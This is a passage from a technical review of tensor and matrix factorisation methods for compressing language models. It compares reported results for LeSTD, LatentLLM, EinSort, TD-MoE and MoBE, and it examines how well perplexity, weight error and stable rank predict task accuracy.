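In the example above, the core holds 80% of the remaining numbers, a problem that Li and colleagues call the dense core bottleneck. LeSTD addresses it by computing the Tucker format and then setting most of the core's entries to zero. It leaves the head index whole so that each head has its own slice of the core. Deleting an entry g adds g² to the squared weight error, so deleting the entries with the smallest absolute values adds the least error. In one slice of GPT-J's core, the largest 30% of the entries held 87.2% of the squared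 norm, so deleting the rest gave a relative error of 36% (√0.128) on that slice. The parameter counts leave out the positions of the surviving entries, which also take memory.

Li and colleagues calculate their compression ratio over attention weights only, which make up about a third of each model. The table converts this ratio to the share of weights removed for Llama 2 13B. Each cell gives WikiText-2 perplexity, MathQA accuracy and GSM8K accuracy, in that order. The original model scores 4.9 / 32% / 23%.

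| Attention removed | Model removed | SVD-LLM | TensorLLM | LeSTD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6% | 9.9 / 30% / 20% | 8.0 / 29% / 19% | 7.0 / 30% / 21% |
| 40% | 13% | 14.9 / 24% / 14% | 10.0 / 26% / 14% | 7.9 / 26% / 17% |
| 60% | 19% | 22.5 / 22% / 10% | 14.1 / 20% / 8% | 11.9 / 23% / 8% |
| 80% | 26% | 34.3 / 16% / 6% | 15.0 / 15% / 3% | 14.0 / 16% / 5% |

LeSTD has the lowest perplexity at every size, but its accuracy is never more than three points above SVD-LLM's and is sometimes lower. With 80% of the attention weights removed, its perplexity is less than half of SVD-LLM's, yet it solves no more problems. Comparing across rows is worse still for perplexity as a predictor. SVD-LLM at 40% and TensorLLM at 80% both have a perplexity of about 15, but SVD-LLM solves 14% of the GSM8K problems and TensorLLM 3%. (Guessing scores 20% on MathQA, so the last two rows of that task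 contain almost no information.)

One likely reason is that Li and colleagues ran SVD-LLM with its recovery step, a light fine-tuning on instructions, but did no retraining for the Tucker methods. Instruction data could help a model answer questions without improving its predictions of Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues also describe the baselines' ratios as "global", so the SVD methods may have compressed the whole model rather than attention alone. If so, they removed far more parameters than the Tucker methods in the same row.

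Two of LeSTD's other results conflict with its mathematics. After each round of deletions, the method refits the surviving entries, and Li and colleagues prove that in exact arithmetic refitting leaves them unchanged. Yet they report that skipping the refit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 9.57 to 11.25, far more than rounding should cause. They also report that raising the rank along the head-width index from 256 to 288 lowered perplexity from 9.53 to 9.26, but that index has only 256 values in GPT-J, so 256 was already the maximum rank.

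### LatentLLM: factorising queries and keys together

LeSTD minimises weight error, whereas *LatentLLM* (Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses activations and minimises the error in the joint output of a pair of matrices. An attention head scores two tokens x and y by xᵀW_qᵀW_k y, where W_q and W_k are its query and key projections, so the scores depend only on the product W_qᵀW_k. If the query projection amplifies a direction that no key matches, a method that compresses the two projections separately will use rank to preserve that direction, although it has no effect on attention.

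LatentLLM forms this 4,096 × 4,096 product for every head, whitens it on both sides with the covariance of the inputs, and stacks the results into a tensor with one slice per head. It then applies a Tucker decomposition that compresses the two long indices and leaves the head index uncompressed, alternating between SVDs for the query directions and the key directions. It factorises the value and output projections as a pair in the same way. The two feed-forward matrices have a non-linear function between them, so for these it alternates between estimating the intermediate activations and refitting each matrix to them.

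Koike-Akino and colleagues also save parameters with a method that works for any two-factor approximation BA. Inserting an invertible matrix J and its inverse, as (BJ)(J⁻¹A), leaves the product unchanged, and a suitable J turns part of A into an identity matrix, which needs no storage. At rank r, the factors of a d × d matrix then take 2dr − r² numbers instead of 2dr. This saves parameters at any rank below d, whereas ordinary factorisation saves them only below d/2. Halving the parameters of a 4,096 × 4,096 projection leaves a rank of about 1,200 instead of 1,024.

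The table compares LatentLLM with whitened SVD, which minimises the output error of each matrix separately. TextVQA is a set of questions about text in images.

| Nominal reduction | Qwen3-8B perplexity, whitened SVD | Qwen3-8B perplexity, LatentLLM | Qwen2.5-VL-7B TextVQA, whitened SVD | Qwen2.5-VL-7B TextVQA, LatentLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9.7 | 9.7 | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| 10% | 16.7 | 11.8 | 79.5% | 80.9% |
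| 20% | 26.0 | 14.2 | 74.8% | 79.3% |
| 30% | 49.3 | 22.4 | 66.3% | 73.9% |
| 40% | 119.2 | 53.9 | 51.8% | 62.1% |

The reductions apply only to the factorised layers. In OPT-6.7B, a nominal 20% reduction shrinks the stored model by 17%, and a nominal 40% reduction shrinks it by 37%. LatentLLM has better perplexity and accuracy than the baseline in every comparison. But if the baseline lacks the identity trick, part of the gain comes from extra rank rather than joint factorisation. At a 10% reduction, a square projection could keep a rank of about 2,800 with the trick and 1,840 without it.

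These results cannot show how well perplexity predicts accuracy, because the two were measured on different models. Koike-Akino and colleagues also used different calibration data, with web text for the language models and examples from the task's own training set for the models that answer questions about images.

Their tests on LLaVA-7B, an older image-and-text model, suggest that multiple-choice scores can mislead. One baseline scales the weights by the covariance itself instead of its square root, which is a mistake in principle. With 10% of the weights removed, it scored 0.4% on TextVQA, against 24.4% for a simple diagonal scaling. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, it scored 37.4% and the diagonal scaling 13.4%. The covariance version stayed at about 37% even with half the weights removed, and its scores by school subject barely moved. A model that always picks the same option would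 produce this pattern, so a comparison on ScienceQA would have favoured a model whose answers probably no longer depended on the questions.

### Feed-forward layers

The argument for sharing across heads doesn't apply to feed-forward layers, which have only two or three large matrices. Li and colleagues still tried LeSTD on GPT-J's feed-forward layers, stacking the two matrices of each layer and keeping 60% of their parameters. The uncompressed model's perplexity is 8.9.

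| Layers compressed | Model removed | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 12% | 9.5 |
| Feed-forward | 25% | 12.4 |
| Both | 37% | 14.3 |

Compressing the feed-forward layers removed twice as many parameters but raised the average loss per token more than four times as much. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and report perplexity and speed for it, but not task accuracy.

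Javanmard and colleagues tested tensor trains on PicoGPT, a model with about a million parameters that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. They replaced the feed-forward matrices with three-core trains, and the attention projections and output head with two-core trains. They trained every model from random weights for 2,000 steps so, as with ALBERT, the trains did not approximate a trained model. Token accuracy is the share of characters the model predicts correctly.

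| Rank | Parameters | Share removed | Reported weight error | Validation loss | Token accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 1,020,224 | – | – | 1.86 | 52.8% |
| 32 | 408,832 | 60% | 5% | 1.85 | 52.4% |
| 16 | 191,872 | 81% | 11% | 1.85 | 51.6% |
| 8 | 110,592 | 89% | 22% | 1.95 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 78,336 | 92% | 34% | 2.22 | 36.8% |

At rank 16, the model has 5.3 times fewer parameters than the dense one and is 1.2 points less accurate. Its loss is slightly lower, so choosing by loss would favour the less accurate model, although neither difference is reliable with one training run per setting. The 5.3 figure is also approximate, since the layer shapes that Javanmard and colleagues list add up to about 0.81 million parameters for the dense model and their formula gives about 0.18 million at rank 16, a factor of 4.5.

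Weight error and accuracy put the four tensor trains in the same order, but both follow the rank. The errors were also not measured on the models in the table. Javanmard and colleagues say they measured them by approximating a dense model with random weights. That seems doubtful too, because the errors are lower than random weights should give. For an attention projection, rank 4 keeps 4 of 64 singular values, which would leave an error above 90% for a random matrix.

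PicoGPT is far too small to show whether the format works in a useful language model. The best-known attempt at that scale is CompactifAI, from Multiverse Computing. Javanmard and colleagues write that its developers, Tomut and colleagues, reported in 2024 that tensor networks compressed Llama 2 7B substantially with a relatively modest drop in accuracy. Their summary doesn't include the share of parameters removed or the tasks used to measure accuracy. They also repeat the developers' result without testing it, so the summary isn't independent evidence of the method's accuracy or of how well approximation error would have predicted it.

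### EinSort: near-perfect reconstruction at a hidden cost

In *EinSort*, Koike-Akino, Liu and Wang (2026) sort the entries of a matrix before factorising it and undo the sorting afterwards. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. Sorting each row in descending order makes both rows (2, 1) and changes the singular values to √10 and 0, so a rank-one factorisation reproduces the sorted matrix exactly. The paper evaluates its weight compression mainly by reconstruction quality.

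Sorting all the entries of a value projection from Qwen3-0.6B made a nearly rank-one approximation almost exact. Sorting only within each row gave a larger error, though still less than a tenth of the error without sorting. But recovering the original matrix also requires storing where each entry came from. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, this takes about 18.6 bits per entry after a full sort, more than the 16 bits of an ordinary stored weight, and 8.6 bits after a row sort. The weight error is tiny because most of the information has moved into the permutation, which the rank does not measure.

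They also prove that a large matrix of sorted uniform random numbers is close to a matrix of rank three or less. Sorting therefore makes even noise look low-rank, so a small approximation error after sorting is not evidence of structure that the model learned.

Koike-Akino and colleagues also prove that reordering a matrix's rows and columns leaves its singular values unchanged, and infer that the permutations in TQCompressor should bring no benefit. That inference holds for truncated SVD but not for the Kronecker products that TQCompressor uses. In the earlier example of a matrix with a 1 in each corner, swapping rows and columns cut the error of a Kronecker product from 87% to zero.

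They reduce the storage needed by letting several slices of a tensor share one permutation, and apply this version to the key–value cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. With the cache of Qwen3-1.7B compressed by 50%, perplexity was 60.0 with plain SVD and 33.2 with the best sorting rule, which stores an extra sign bit for every entry as well as the shared permutation. These results are for temporarily stored activations, so they don't show that a model would keep its accuracy if its weights were sorted and factorised.

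## The 2026 comparison of tensor and matrix factorisation

Developers of tensor methods have mostly tested them on their own choice of models, sizes and baselines. Zagitov and colleagues tested several of these methods and matrix factorisation under one protocol. They concluded that tensor decompositions do not work for compressing a trained language model without substantial retraining afterwards. They measured perplexity, task accuracy and residual-stream drift, often on the same compressed models, so their results also show how well these measures agree.

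### Almost deleting a run of blocks

The 2026 comparison compressed consecutive blocks of the two dense models, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, from the middle onwards, adding one block at a time. The longest runs were seven of GPT-J's 28 blocks and eight of Llama's 32. It avoided the earliest blocks, which are sensitive to compression. In tests on single Llama layers, factorising an early layer raised perplexity far more than deleting it did.

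The 2026 comparison factorises attention in the Tucker format, as TensorLLM does, and the feed-forward matrices as 12-core tensor trains. One further setting combines these formats, and another uses tensor trains for every matrix. All ranks are capped at 64. In Llama 2 7B, this makes an attention layer 240 times smaller and a feed-forward layer 399 times smaller. A block made entirely of tensor trains keeps only about 0.4% of its parameters.

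Zagitov and colleagues then tried to repair the models by freezing the factors and training rank-16 LoRA adapters for 100 steps on WikiText-2. The table gives some of their results before and after this repair. Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score 35%. The shares exclude the embedding table.

| Model | What they factorised | Blocks | Share removed | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Accuracy |
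| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | Nothing | – | 0% | 8.9 | 11.7 | 50.5% |
| | Attention (Tucker) | 5 | 5.7% | 13.1 → 9.9 | 14.9 → 14.2 | 45.8% → 47.3% |
| | Attention (Tucker) | 6 | 6.9% | 14.9 → 10.5 | 16.0 → 15.1 | 44.8% → 46.7% |
| | All matrices (trains) | 5 | 17.2% | 29.4 → 12.2 | 30.2 → 20.3 | 39.7% → 45.2% |
| | All matrices (trains) | 6 | 20.6% | 37.3 → 13.5 | 36.7 → 21.3 | 39.3% → 43.9% |
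| Llama 2 7B | Nothing | – | 0% | 5.1 | 6.6 | 56.2% |
| | All matrices (trains) | 3 | 9.2% | 7.0 → 6.0 | 9.0 → 8.7 | 51.9% → 51.9% |
| | Attention (Tucker) | 7 | 7.1% | 7.5 → 6.2 | 9.7 → 9.0 | 49.3% → 51.3% |
| | Feed-forward (trains) | 7 | 14.3% | 11.5 → 8.2 | 14.1 → 12.2 | 46.9% → 47.7% |
| | All matrices (trains) | 6 | 18.3% | 12.5 → 8.8 | 15.0 → 12.8 | 45.7% → 46.1% |

Before repair, ranking the compressed versions of each model by perplexity on either text gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Perplexity also tracks accuracy better than parameter count does. In Llama, factorising three whole blocks removed more parameters than factorising the attention layers of seven blocks, yet gave lower perplexity and higher accuracy.

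Repair weakens this relation, because the adapters are trained on the same collection of text used to measure WikiText-2 perplexity. After repair, GPT-J with five blocks of tensor trains has a WikiText-2 perplexity of 12.2, better than the 13.1 of the unrepaired model with five factorised attention layers, but its accuracy is slightly lower. The same reversal occurs in the six-block versions. C4 perplexity can err in the opposite direction. The repaired five-block model has a much higher C4 perplexity than the unrepaired model with six factorised attention layers (20.3 against 16.0), although their accuracies are 45.2% and 44.8%. These accuracy differences are small enough to be noise, but the effect of repair on perplexity is not. With a single block of tensor trains in GPT-J, repair brought WikiText-2 perplexity almost back to the original model's and raised C4 perplexity from 12.6 to 13.7.

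### Truncated SVD and simple rounding

To compare formats at a similar size, Zagitov and colleagues combined Tucker attention in GPT-J with truncated SVD of the feed-forward matrices. They call the truncated SVD LASER, though here the name means truncation at a fixed rank of 512 or 1,024. With about 17% of the parameters removed, the rank-1,024 version has a C4 perplexity of about 19, while the combinations with tensor trains exceed 28.

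The gap may come partly from how the settings distribute compression across blocks. SVD at rank 1,024 keeps 31% of the parameters in a GPT-J feed-forward matrix, so reaching 17% compression takes about six blocks. The tensor trains reach it by removing nearly all the feed-forward parameters in five. The tensor-train ranks are fixed, so the experiment does not test whether milder compression across more blocks would do better. Repair also matters as much as the format. After repair, the combination of Tucker attention and feed-forward tensor trains has a C4 perplexity of 19.0, the same as the SVD hybrid without repair.

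The single-layer experiments on Llama give a fairer comparison, because truncated SVD at rank 1,024 and tensor trains that treat each head separately both remove half of an attention layer. Zagitov and colleagues report very large jumps in perplexity for the tensor trains in the first attention layer and none for SVD. In later layers, the attention factorisations usually stay much closer to the original model.

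They also compared all the factorisations with round-to-nearest quantisation, which needs no calibration data or training. Rounding GPT-J's weights to 8 or 4 bits caused no perceptible rise in C4 perplexity, even at the largest saving tested, about 18%, which is roughly what storing the seven blocks in 4 bits instead of 16 would save. Among the factorisations, only HASSLE-free came close, and only at small savings. It adds a sparse matrix to the low-rank factors, which keeps a few large weights exact.

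The contrast resembles the one between May and colleagues' one-bit and shortened word vectors, because rounding keeps every direction of the matrix while these tensor trains discard nearly all of them. The result is strong evidence against replacing 4-bit rounding with factorisation at this size. However, the comparison uses only perplexity, and the largest saving is far below the 75% that rounding every block to 4 bits would give.

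### Two ways to factorise a mixture of experts

Many recent large models replace the feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller feed-forward networks. For each token, a small matrix called the router scores all the experts. The model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and runs eight per token. Running only a few experts saves computation but not memory, because the device still has to store all of them.

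The experts of one layer learn from related text, so they may have structure in common. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TD-MoE*, look for it with a single tensor:

1. They stack the corresponding matrices of all K experts into a K × d_out × d_in tensor, where d_out and d_in are the dimensions of one matrix.
2. They rescale the input index using the covariance of the activations, or the output index using the covariance of the loss gradients. Both come from 256 samples of WikiText-2.
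3. They compute a Tucker decomposition with ranks r₁, r₂ and r₃, one for each index.
4. They undo the rescaling inside the factor matrices, so it adds no work when the model runs.

If r₁ is smaller than K, the layer stores r₁ "meta-experts" and rebuilds each expert as a mixture of them. Many combinations of ranks fit a given budget, and the method picks the one whose size is closest to the target, regardless of which has the smallest error.

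The printed rescaling formulas multiply the weights by the inverse square root of the covariance. Minimising output error requires the square root, not its inverse, as in SVD-LLM, so the printed version would best preserve the rarest input directions. This may be a notation error.

Chen, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *MoBE*, share something else between the experts. They approximate the gate matrix and the up matrix of expert i by

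Ŵᵢ = Aᵢ f(αᵢ₁B₁ + … + αᵢₘBₘ).

The m basis matrices B belong to the whole layer, while the square matrix Aᵢ and the mixing weights α belong to one expert. The mixing weights are non-negative and add up to one, and f is a non-linear function such as tanh. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, m is 32 and a gate matrix is 768 × 2,048, so the gate matrices of one layer need:

- original: 128 × 768 × 2,048 = 201 million
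- private matrices A: 128 × 768 × 768 = 75 million
- shared matrices B: 32 × 768 × 2,048 = 50 million

This shrinks the gate and up matrices by 37.5%. MoBE leaves the down matrices intact because earlier research suggests that they store important knowledge and compress badly. The layer therefore shrinks by a quarter and the whole model by 24%.

Chen and colleagues fit all these matrices by gradient descent. Their objective is plain weight error, and they use no calibration data.

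### Why MoBE won

Zagitov and colleagues compressed 24 of the mixture-of-experts layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, starting in the middle and working outwards. With TD-MoE they removed 20% or 40% of each layer. C4 perplexity rose substantially with TD-MoE but stayed close to the original at every size with MoBE. They plot accuracy only for TD-MoE, so the evidence favouring MoBE comes from perplexity and residual-stream drift.

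Their explanation is that the experts are too different from one another for the Tucker format. They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 experts per layer, by removing 40% of each compressed layer in two ways:

| Setting | Expert rank | Output rank | Input rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep all experts distinct | 32 | 1,720 | 2,664 |
| Merge experts, keep more features | 20 | 2,496 | 2,880 |

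Both settings store about the same number of parameters, but merging the experts gave lower accuracy on every benchmark. MoBE also shares matrices between experts, so sharing is not harmful in itself. But each expert in MoBE keeps a private matrix, Aᵢ, which is square, with sides as long as the shorter side of the original weight matrix, so the rank of the expert's weight matrix does not have to fall.

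MoBE's success casts some doubt on the broader conclusion that weight error is the wrong thing to minimise. MoBE uses only the weights, whereas TD-MoE uses activations or gradients. In tests by Chen and colleagues, MoBE performed best and also had the lowest weight error. Its squared error was consistently lower, often by more than half, than that of two earlier factorisations: MoLAE, which applies SVD to groups of stacked expert matrices, and D²-MoE, which stores an average expert plus low-rank corrections. The table shows the results on Qwen3-30B-A3B with 24% of the parameters removed. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and MultiPL-E tests programming in several languages.

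| Method | Average of 15 tests | MMLU | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | MultiPL-E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 78.6% | 87.6% | 96.4% | 51.3% | 70.6% |
| MoBE | 75.8% | 85.6% | 95.2% | 45.2% | 61.9% |
| MoLAE | 67.5% | 80.3% | 91.4% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| D²-MoE | 66.4% | 83.3% | 93.0% | 29.1% | 44.0% |

MoBE lost 2 points on MMLU and about 1 on GSM8K, but 6 on AIME and almost 9 on MultiPL-E. A single error figure could be enough to pick the best method here, but not to predict losses this uneven. D²-MoE beat MoLAE on MMLU and GSM8K but lost to it on the harder mathematics and on code. On three much larger models, MoBE removed 24% to 30% of the parameters and lost 0.6 to 1.3 points on average.

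### TD-MoE's own results

Xu and colleagues published TD-MoE at ICLR 2026, with much better results than Zagitov and colleagues. They compared it mainly with NAEE, which deletes whole experts, and MoE-SVD, which factorises experts individually. MoBE was not among the main baselines. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests, on which guessing scores about 31%. The TD-MoE rows are for the version that rescales the inputs.

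| Model and share removed | Method | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-57B, 0% | Original | 5.1 | 8.9 | 59% |
| Qwen2-57B, 20% | NAEE | 7.0 | 10.5 | 56% |
| | MoE-SVD | 5.4 | 11.6 | 56% |
| | TD-MoE | 6.7 | 10.3 | 58% |
| Mixtral-8×7B, 0% | Original | 3.8 | 7.2 | 63% |
| Mixtral-8×7B, 40% | NAEE | 6.4 | 13.9 | 48% |
| | MoE-SVD | 6.7 | 12.4 | 50% |
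| | TD-MoE | 7.2 | 11.4 | 54% |
| Mixtral-8×7B, 60% | NAEE | 11.4 | 31.2 | 36% |
| | MoE-SVD | 13.5 | 39.5 | 37% |
| | TD-MoE | 13.6 | 19.6 | 45% |

Xu and colleagues ran six comparisons. The method with the lowest C4 perplexity was the most accurate in all six, but the method with the lowest WikiText-2 perplexity was the most accurate in only three. The three WikiText-2 failures are odd because TD-MoE calibrates on that dataset and should have an advantage there.

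The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because TD-MoE can beat methods that treat every expert separately and still lose to MoBE. The papers also emphasise different measures. On Qwen2-57B with 20% removed, TD-MoE raised C4 perplexity by 17% and lowered accuracy by only one point. This damage would be clear on a perplexity curve, but Xu and colleagues describe the accuracy as almost lossless.

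Zagitov and colleagues seem to have found something similar on Qwen3. They suggest that moderate TD-MoE compression may act mainly as denoising, which makes sense only if accuracy held up while perplexity rose. They compare this effect with LASER's accuracy gains. One reason they give for it is that their schedule avoids three "super experts" in the model's early layers. Earlier research found that deleting these three raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9.

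Factorisation and rounding can also work together. Xu and colleagues rounded TD-MoE's factors for Mixtral to 4 bits. With 20% removed, average perplexity went from 9.81 to 9.70 and accuracy stayed at 66% over five of the tests. (They list 63% for the original model beside this, but that is its average over all seven tests. Over the same five it scores 67%, so compression brought no gain.)

Perplexity is not a useful measure of quality for GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI designed the model for a specific chat format, and on raw text its perplexity before compression is 504 on WikiText-2 and 270 on C4. Both figures fell steadily as more layers were compressed with TD-MoE, which would normally indicate that the model was improving. Zagitov and colleagues attribute the fall to predictions drifting towards more generic text, and treat accuracy as the reliable signal for this model.

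### Drift and critical weights

Zagitov and colleagues measured residual-stream drift to find out what goes wrong. Compressed models with low perplexity kept the direction and length of the residual-stream vectors, while those with high perplexity turned the vectors, shortened them, or both. They conclude that tensor formats degrade a model by progressively distorting the geometry of the residual stream.

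Before repair, drift follows perplexity within one model. In GPT-J with five blocks compressed, the average angle was 16.6 degrees after factorising attention and 28.2 degrees after factorising everything. Repair reversed this relation in all eight compressed dense models in the table above, increasing the angle while lowering both perplexities. Accuracy rose in seven of them. A repaired model can evidently make good predictions from vectors that point further away from the original's. The angle is also not comparable between models. GPT-J with five blocks of tensor trains lost 10.8 points of accuracy at 28 degrees, while Llama with six lost 10.5 points at 40 degrees.

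They also examined "super weights", single parameters whose removal can raise perplexity by several orders of magnitude. Llama 2 7B has a known one in a down matrix near the start of the network. Truncated SVD can easily miss such a weight because it minimises the sum of squared errors over the whole matrix. In a random matrix of this shape, 4,096 × 11,008, whose entries have typical size s, the largest singular value is about 169s. One entry of size 50s, taken alone, contributes a singular value of only 50s, so truncation can lose it.

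Zagitov and colleagues truncated the matrix at increasing ranks. Recovering the super weight required a rank of at least 1,500. At rank 1,500, the factors hold 22.7 million numbers, half as many as the matrix. Recovering all the weights that HASSLE-free selected as important required nearly full rank. The researchers repeated the test on a matrix in layer 17 that has no known super weight, and recovering its important weights also required nearly full rank.

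They infer that faithful reconstruction needs ranks far higher than those used in practice. Preserving the super weight alone does not require such high ranks. Removing 20% of Llama 2 7B by cutting only the feed-forward matrices leaves them with a rank of about 2,056, which is more than enough. The super weight is a single number, so it can also be stored separately with almost no extra storage, and they found that LoRA training restored it to within 0.0001.

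This super weight also cannot explain the losses in the main Llama experiments, which compressed blocks 16 to 23 and left the early matrix intact. The wider set of important weights is a more plausible explanation, and the researchers tested it by storing a few entries exactly and fitting a tensor train to the rest. They kept one entry in a million or one in two million, which is 67 or 34 entries in a GPT-J feed-forward matrix. This substantially lowered GPT-J's C4 perplexity when they compressed the longest run of blocks, but made almost no difference to Llama.

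### The operator-norm argument

The paper argues on theoretical grounds that tensor methods control the wrong norm of the error matrix W − Ŵ. Errors pass from layer to layer through matrix multiplications, so the relevant norm is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector. Folding a matrix into a tensor preserves its Frobenius norm but not its operator norm.

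The natural counterpart of the operator norm for tensors is the largest value the tensor can produce from one unit vector per index. For a matrix folded into more than two indices, this norm considers only inputs and outputs that are products of smaller vectors. For example, the 4 × 4 matrix with a 1 in each corner and zeros elsewhere stretches (1, 0, 0, 1) by a factor of 2, so its operator norm is 2. Folded into a 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 tensor, it has a tensor norm of only 1, because (1, 0, 0, 1) is not a product of two vectors with two entries each. Zagitov and colleagues cite a result that the ratio of the two norms can reach √min(m, n) for an m × n matrix. This is 2 for a 4 × 4 matrix, so the example is a worst case.

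They then bound the error. Let σ₁, σ₂, … be the singular values of one unfolding of the tensor, which has d indices, and let k be the rank kept along that unfolding. No approximation of rank k can have an operator error below σₖ₊₁. For tensor truncation, they derive

‖W − Ŵ‖ / σₖ₊₁ ≤ √d · √(1 + (σₖ₊₂/σₖ₊₁)² + (σₖ₊₃/σₖ₊₁)² + …),

with the operator norm on the left. The right-hand side is large when the singular values fall slowly, because every dropped value then adds almost 1 to the sum. If the i-th singular value is proportional to i^(−α), the bound grows with the size of the matrix whenever α is below 0.5. They fitted α to the expert tensors of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It was between 0.02 and 0.19 for the expert index, between 0.04 and 0.08 for the output index, and between 0.13 and 0.41 for the input index.

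These measurements show that the spectra are very flat, but the inequality cannot show that the error is large because it is only an upper bound. A tensor method could have a small operator error in every case where the bound is large. Zagitov and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe a worst-case separation and that the practical gap may be smaller. They still call the bounds "sufficient conditions for the observed failure", which an upper bound on the error cannot provide.

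Flat spectra limit the gap for the Tucker format. Its usual algorithms project the tensor onto a few directions along each index, and a projection cannot lengthen a vector, so the operator error in any unfolding is at most √2 times σ₁. The output index of a Qwen3 expert tensor has 768 singular values. With α = 0.05 and half of them kept, σ₁ is 1.35 times the largest singular value dropped, so the operator error is at most 1.9 times the best possible, whereas the paper's bound allows a factor of 33.

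The flat spectrum explains why compression hurts, for both tensors and matrices. In the same example, the dropped half holds 46% of the sum of squares, so any method that keeps 384 directions of this unfolding has a weight error of at least 68% of the norm. Ordinary SVD of single experts has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues estimated the effective rank of expert matrices in several open models and found it consistently above the break-even rank.

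Earlier results also show that operator error does not determine how well a compressed model works. Plain SVD minimises operator error at a given rank, yet SVD-LLM, which has a larger operator error but a smaller output error, did far better on LLaMA-7B. Operator error, like weight error, does not depend on which inputs the model receives. Zagitov and colleagues write that the drift they observed tracks operator error, but they report only angles, lengths and perplexities as evidence.

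### Heavier repair, or a different order of entries

In their August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues accept the claim that minimising weight error does not preserve what a model does. They call retraining after factorisation "healing". Because the LoRA repair only partly succeeded, they infer that healing should be a full training stage.

This is plausible, since distillation restored most of the accuracy of heavily factorised BERT models. But 100 steps on Wikipedia text are weak evidence of how much a full stage would recover. Zagitov and colleagues describe their repair as a lower bound on recoverability and make no claim about full fine-tuning. They also warn that their conclusions may not carry over to models trained with other optimisers, such as Muon, which can have quite different spectra.

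EinSort addresses flat spectra without retraining by sorting entries before factorising them. Koike-Akino and colleagues tested it on π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, at a weight compression rate of 0.4. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark.

| Method | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 97.8% |
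| EinSort | 97.1% |
| LatentLLM | 57.4% |
| SVD-LLM | 49.5% |
| Plain SVD | 17.8% |
| ASVD | 4.3% |

EinSort loses almost no accuracy where every other factorisation fails on at least two-fifths of the tasks. ASVD does worse than plain SVD in this comparison, although it does better on language models. The comparison is fair only if the compression rate includes what EinSort stores besides the factors. In one example in the paper by Koike-Akino and colleagues, a shared permutation takes about 0.4 bits per weight and the sign takes one more bit, which together make up about 9% of a 16-bit weight.

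## Predicting accuracy from weight spectra, reconstruction error and perplexity

Measuring residual-stream drift or perplexity requires compressing the model and running it. Xu tried to avoid both steps by predicting the loss of accuracy from the singular values of the original weights. If this worked, a team could estimate the accuracy loss for fifty compression settings in minutes and compress the model only with the promising ones.

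Xu tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. He compressed the attention projections, the feed-forward matrices or both, and kept 10% to 90% of the parameters. The experiments compared plain SVD, ASVD, a version of ASVD that uses the singular values to decide how much to cut from each layer, and SVD-LLM without its whitening step. That last method truncates the plain SVD and then refits the factors to calibration data. Accuracy was measured on six multiple-choice tests.

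### Stable rank as a predictor

The predictor uses the **stable rank** of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest:

ρ = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

A matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 130/100 = 1.3, because one direction holds most of the norm. If all four values were equal, the stable rank would be 4. A high stable rank means the norm is spread over many directions, so truncation discards more of it.

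Xu averages the stable rank over the compressed matrices, giving larger matrices more weight, and multiplies the average by γ, the share of parameters kept. A regression then fits the line

predicted loss = a + b × γ × ρ.

The table gives leave-one-out correlations between predicted and actual accuracy loss. Each cell uses the formula that did best there, which was not always this one.

| Method | Attention | Feed-forward | Both | All settings pooled |
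| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SVD | 0.465 | 0.298 | 0.718 | 0.280 |
| ASVD | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.773 |
| ASVD, cuts set by stable rank | 0.560 | 0.542 | 0.227 | 0.441 |
| SVD-LLM | 0.536 | 0.756 | 0.286 | 0.674 |

The headline correlations are 0.890 for attention layers and 0.839 for feed-forward layers. Both come from ASVD, although the paper's introduction presents them as results across all the methods. The best correlation for perplexity over all settings was 0.093.

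### Problems with the formula

Each correlation is the highest among 62 candidate formulas, of which Xu wrote 42 in advance and a genetic search found 20. Most fits had only 16 data points. With 16 points, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 0.26 away from zero, and the largest of 62 independent ones would be around 0.55. Chance probably inflates the reported correlations by less than this, because the candidates overlap and noise scores lower under leave-one-out testing than in an ordinary fit. Still, a value such as 0.47 or 0.54 for one type of layer is weak evidence of a real relationship.

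The correlation of 0.890 is too high to be explained by luck, but with 16 data points its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.96, even before accounting for the selection. The remaining errors are also large, at about 46% of the spread of the losses. If the losses in a sample had a standard deviation of 15 points, the forecasts would typically miss by about 7 points.

The paper lacks the most important baseline, a straight line in γ alone, which might predict the loss almost as well as the headline formula. This line is one of the 42 templates, but the paper doesn't report its score, and Xu acknowledges that the comparison with such simple forms is still to be done. Xu also didn't fit the formula on one family of models and test it on the other. The headline formula is missing from both printed lists of candidates, though they include a similar product with another measure of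 rank.

More fundamentally, the formula conflicts with Xu's explanation of it. Xu describes γ as the aggressiveness of the compression and the stable rank as the matrix's resistance to it, so the damage should grow with their product. But the paper defines γ as the share of parameters kept, which falls as compression gets more aggressive. If one model has a stable rank of 20 and keeps 80% of its parameters, and another has a stable rank of 40 and keeps 40%, the product is 16 for both. The formula therefore predicts the same loss for a mild cut to a model that is easy to compress and a deep cut to one that is hard.

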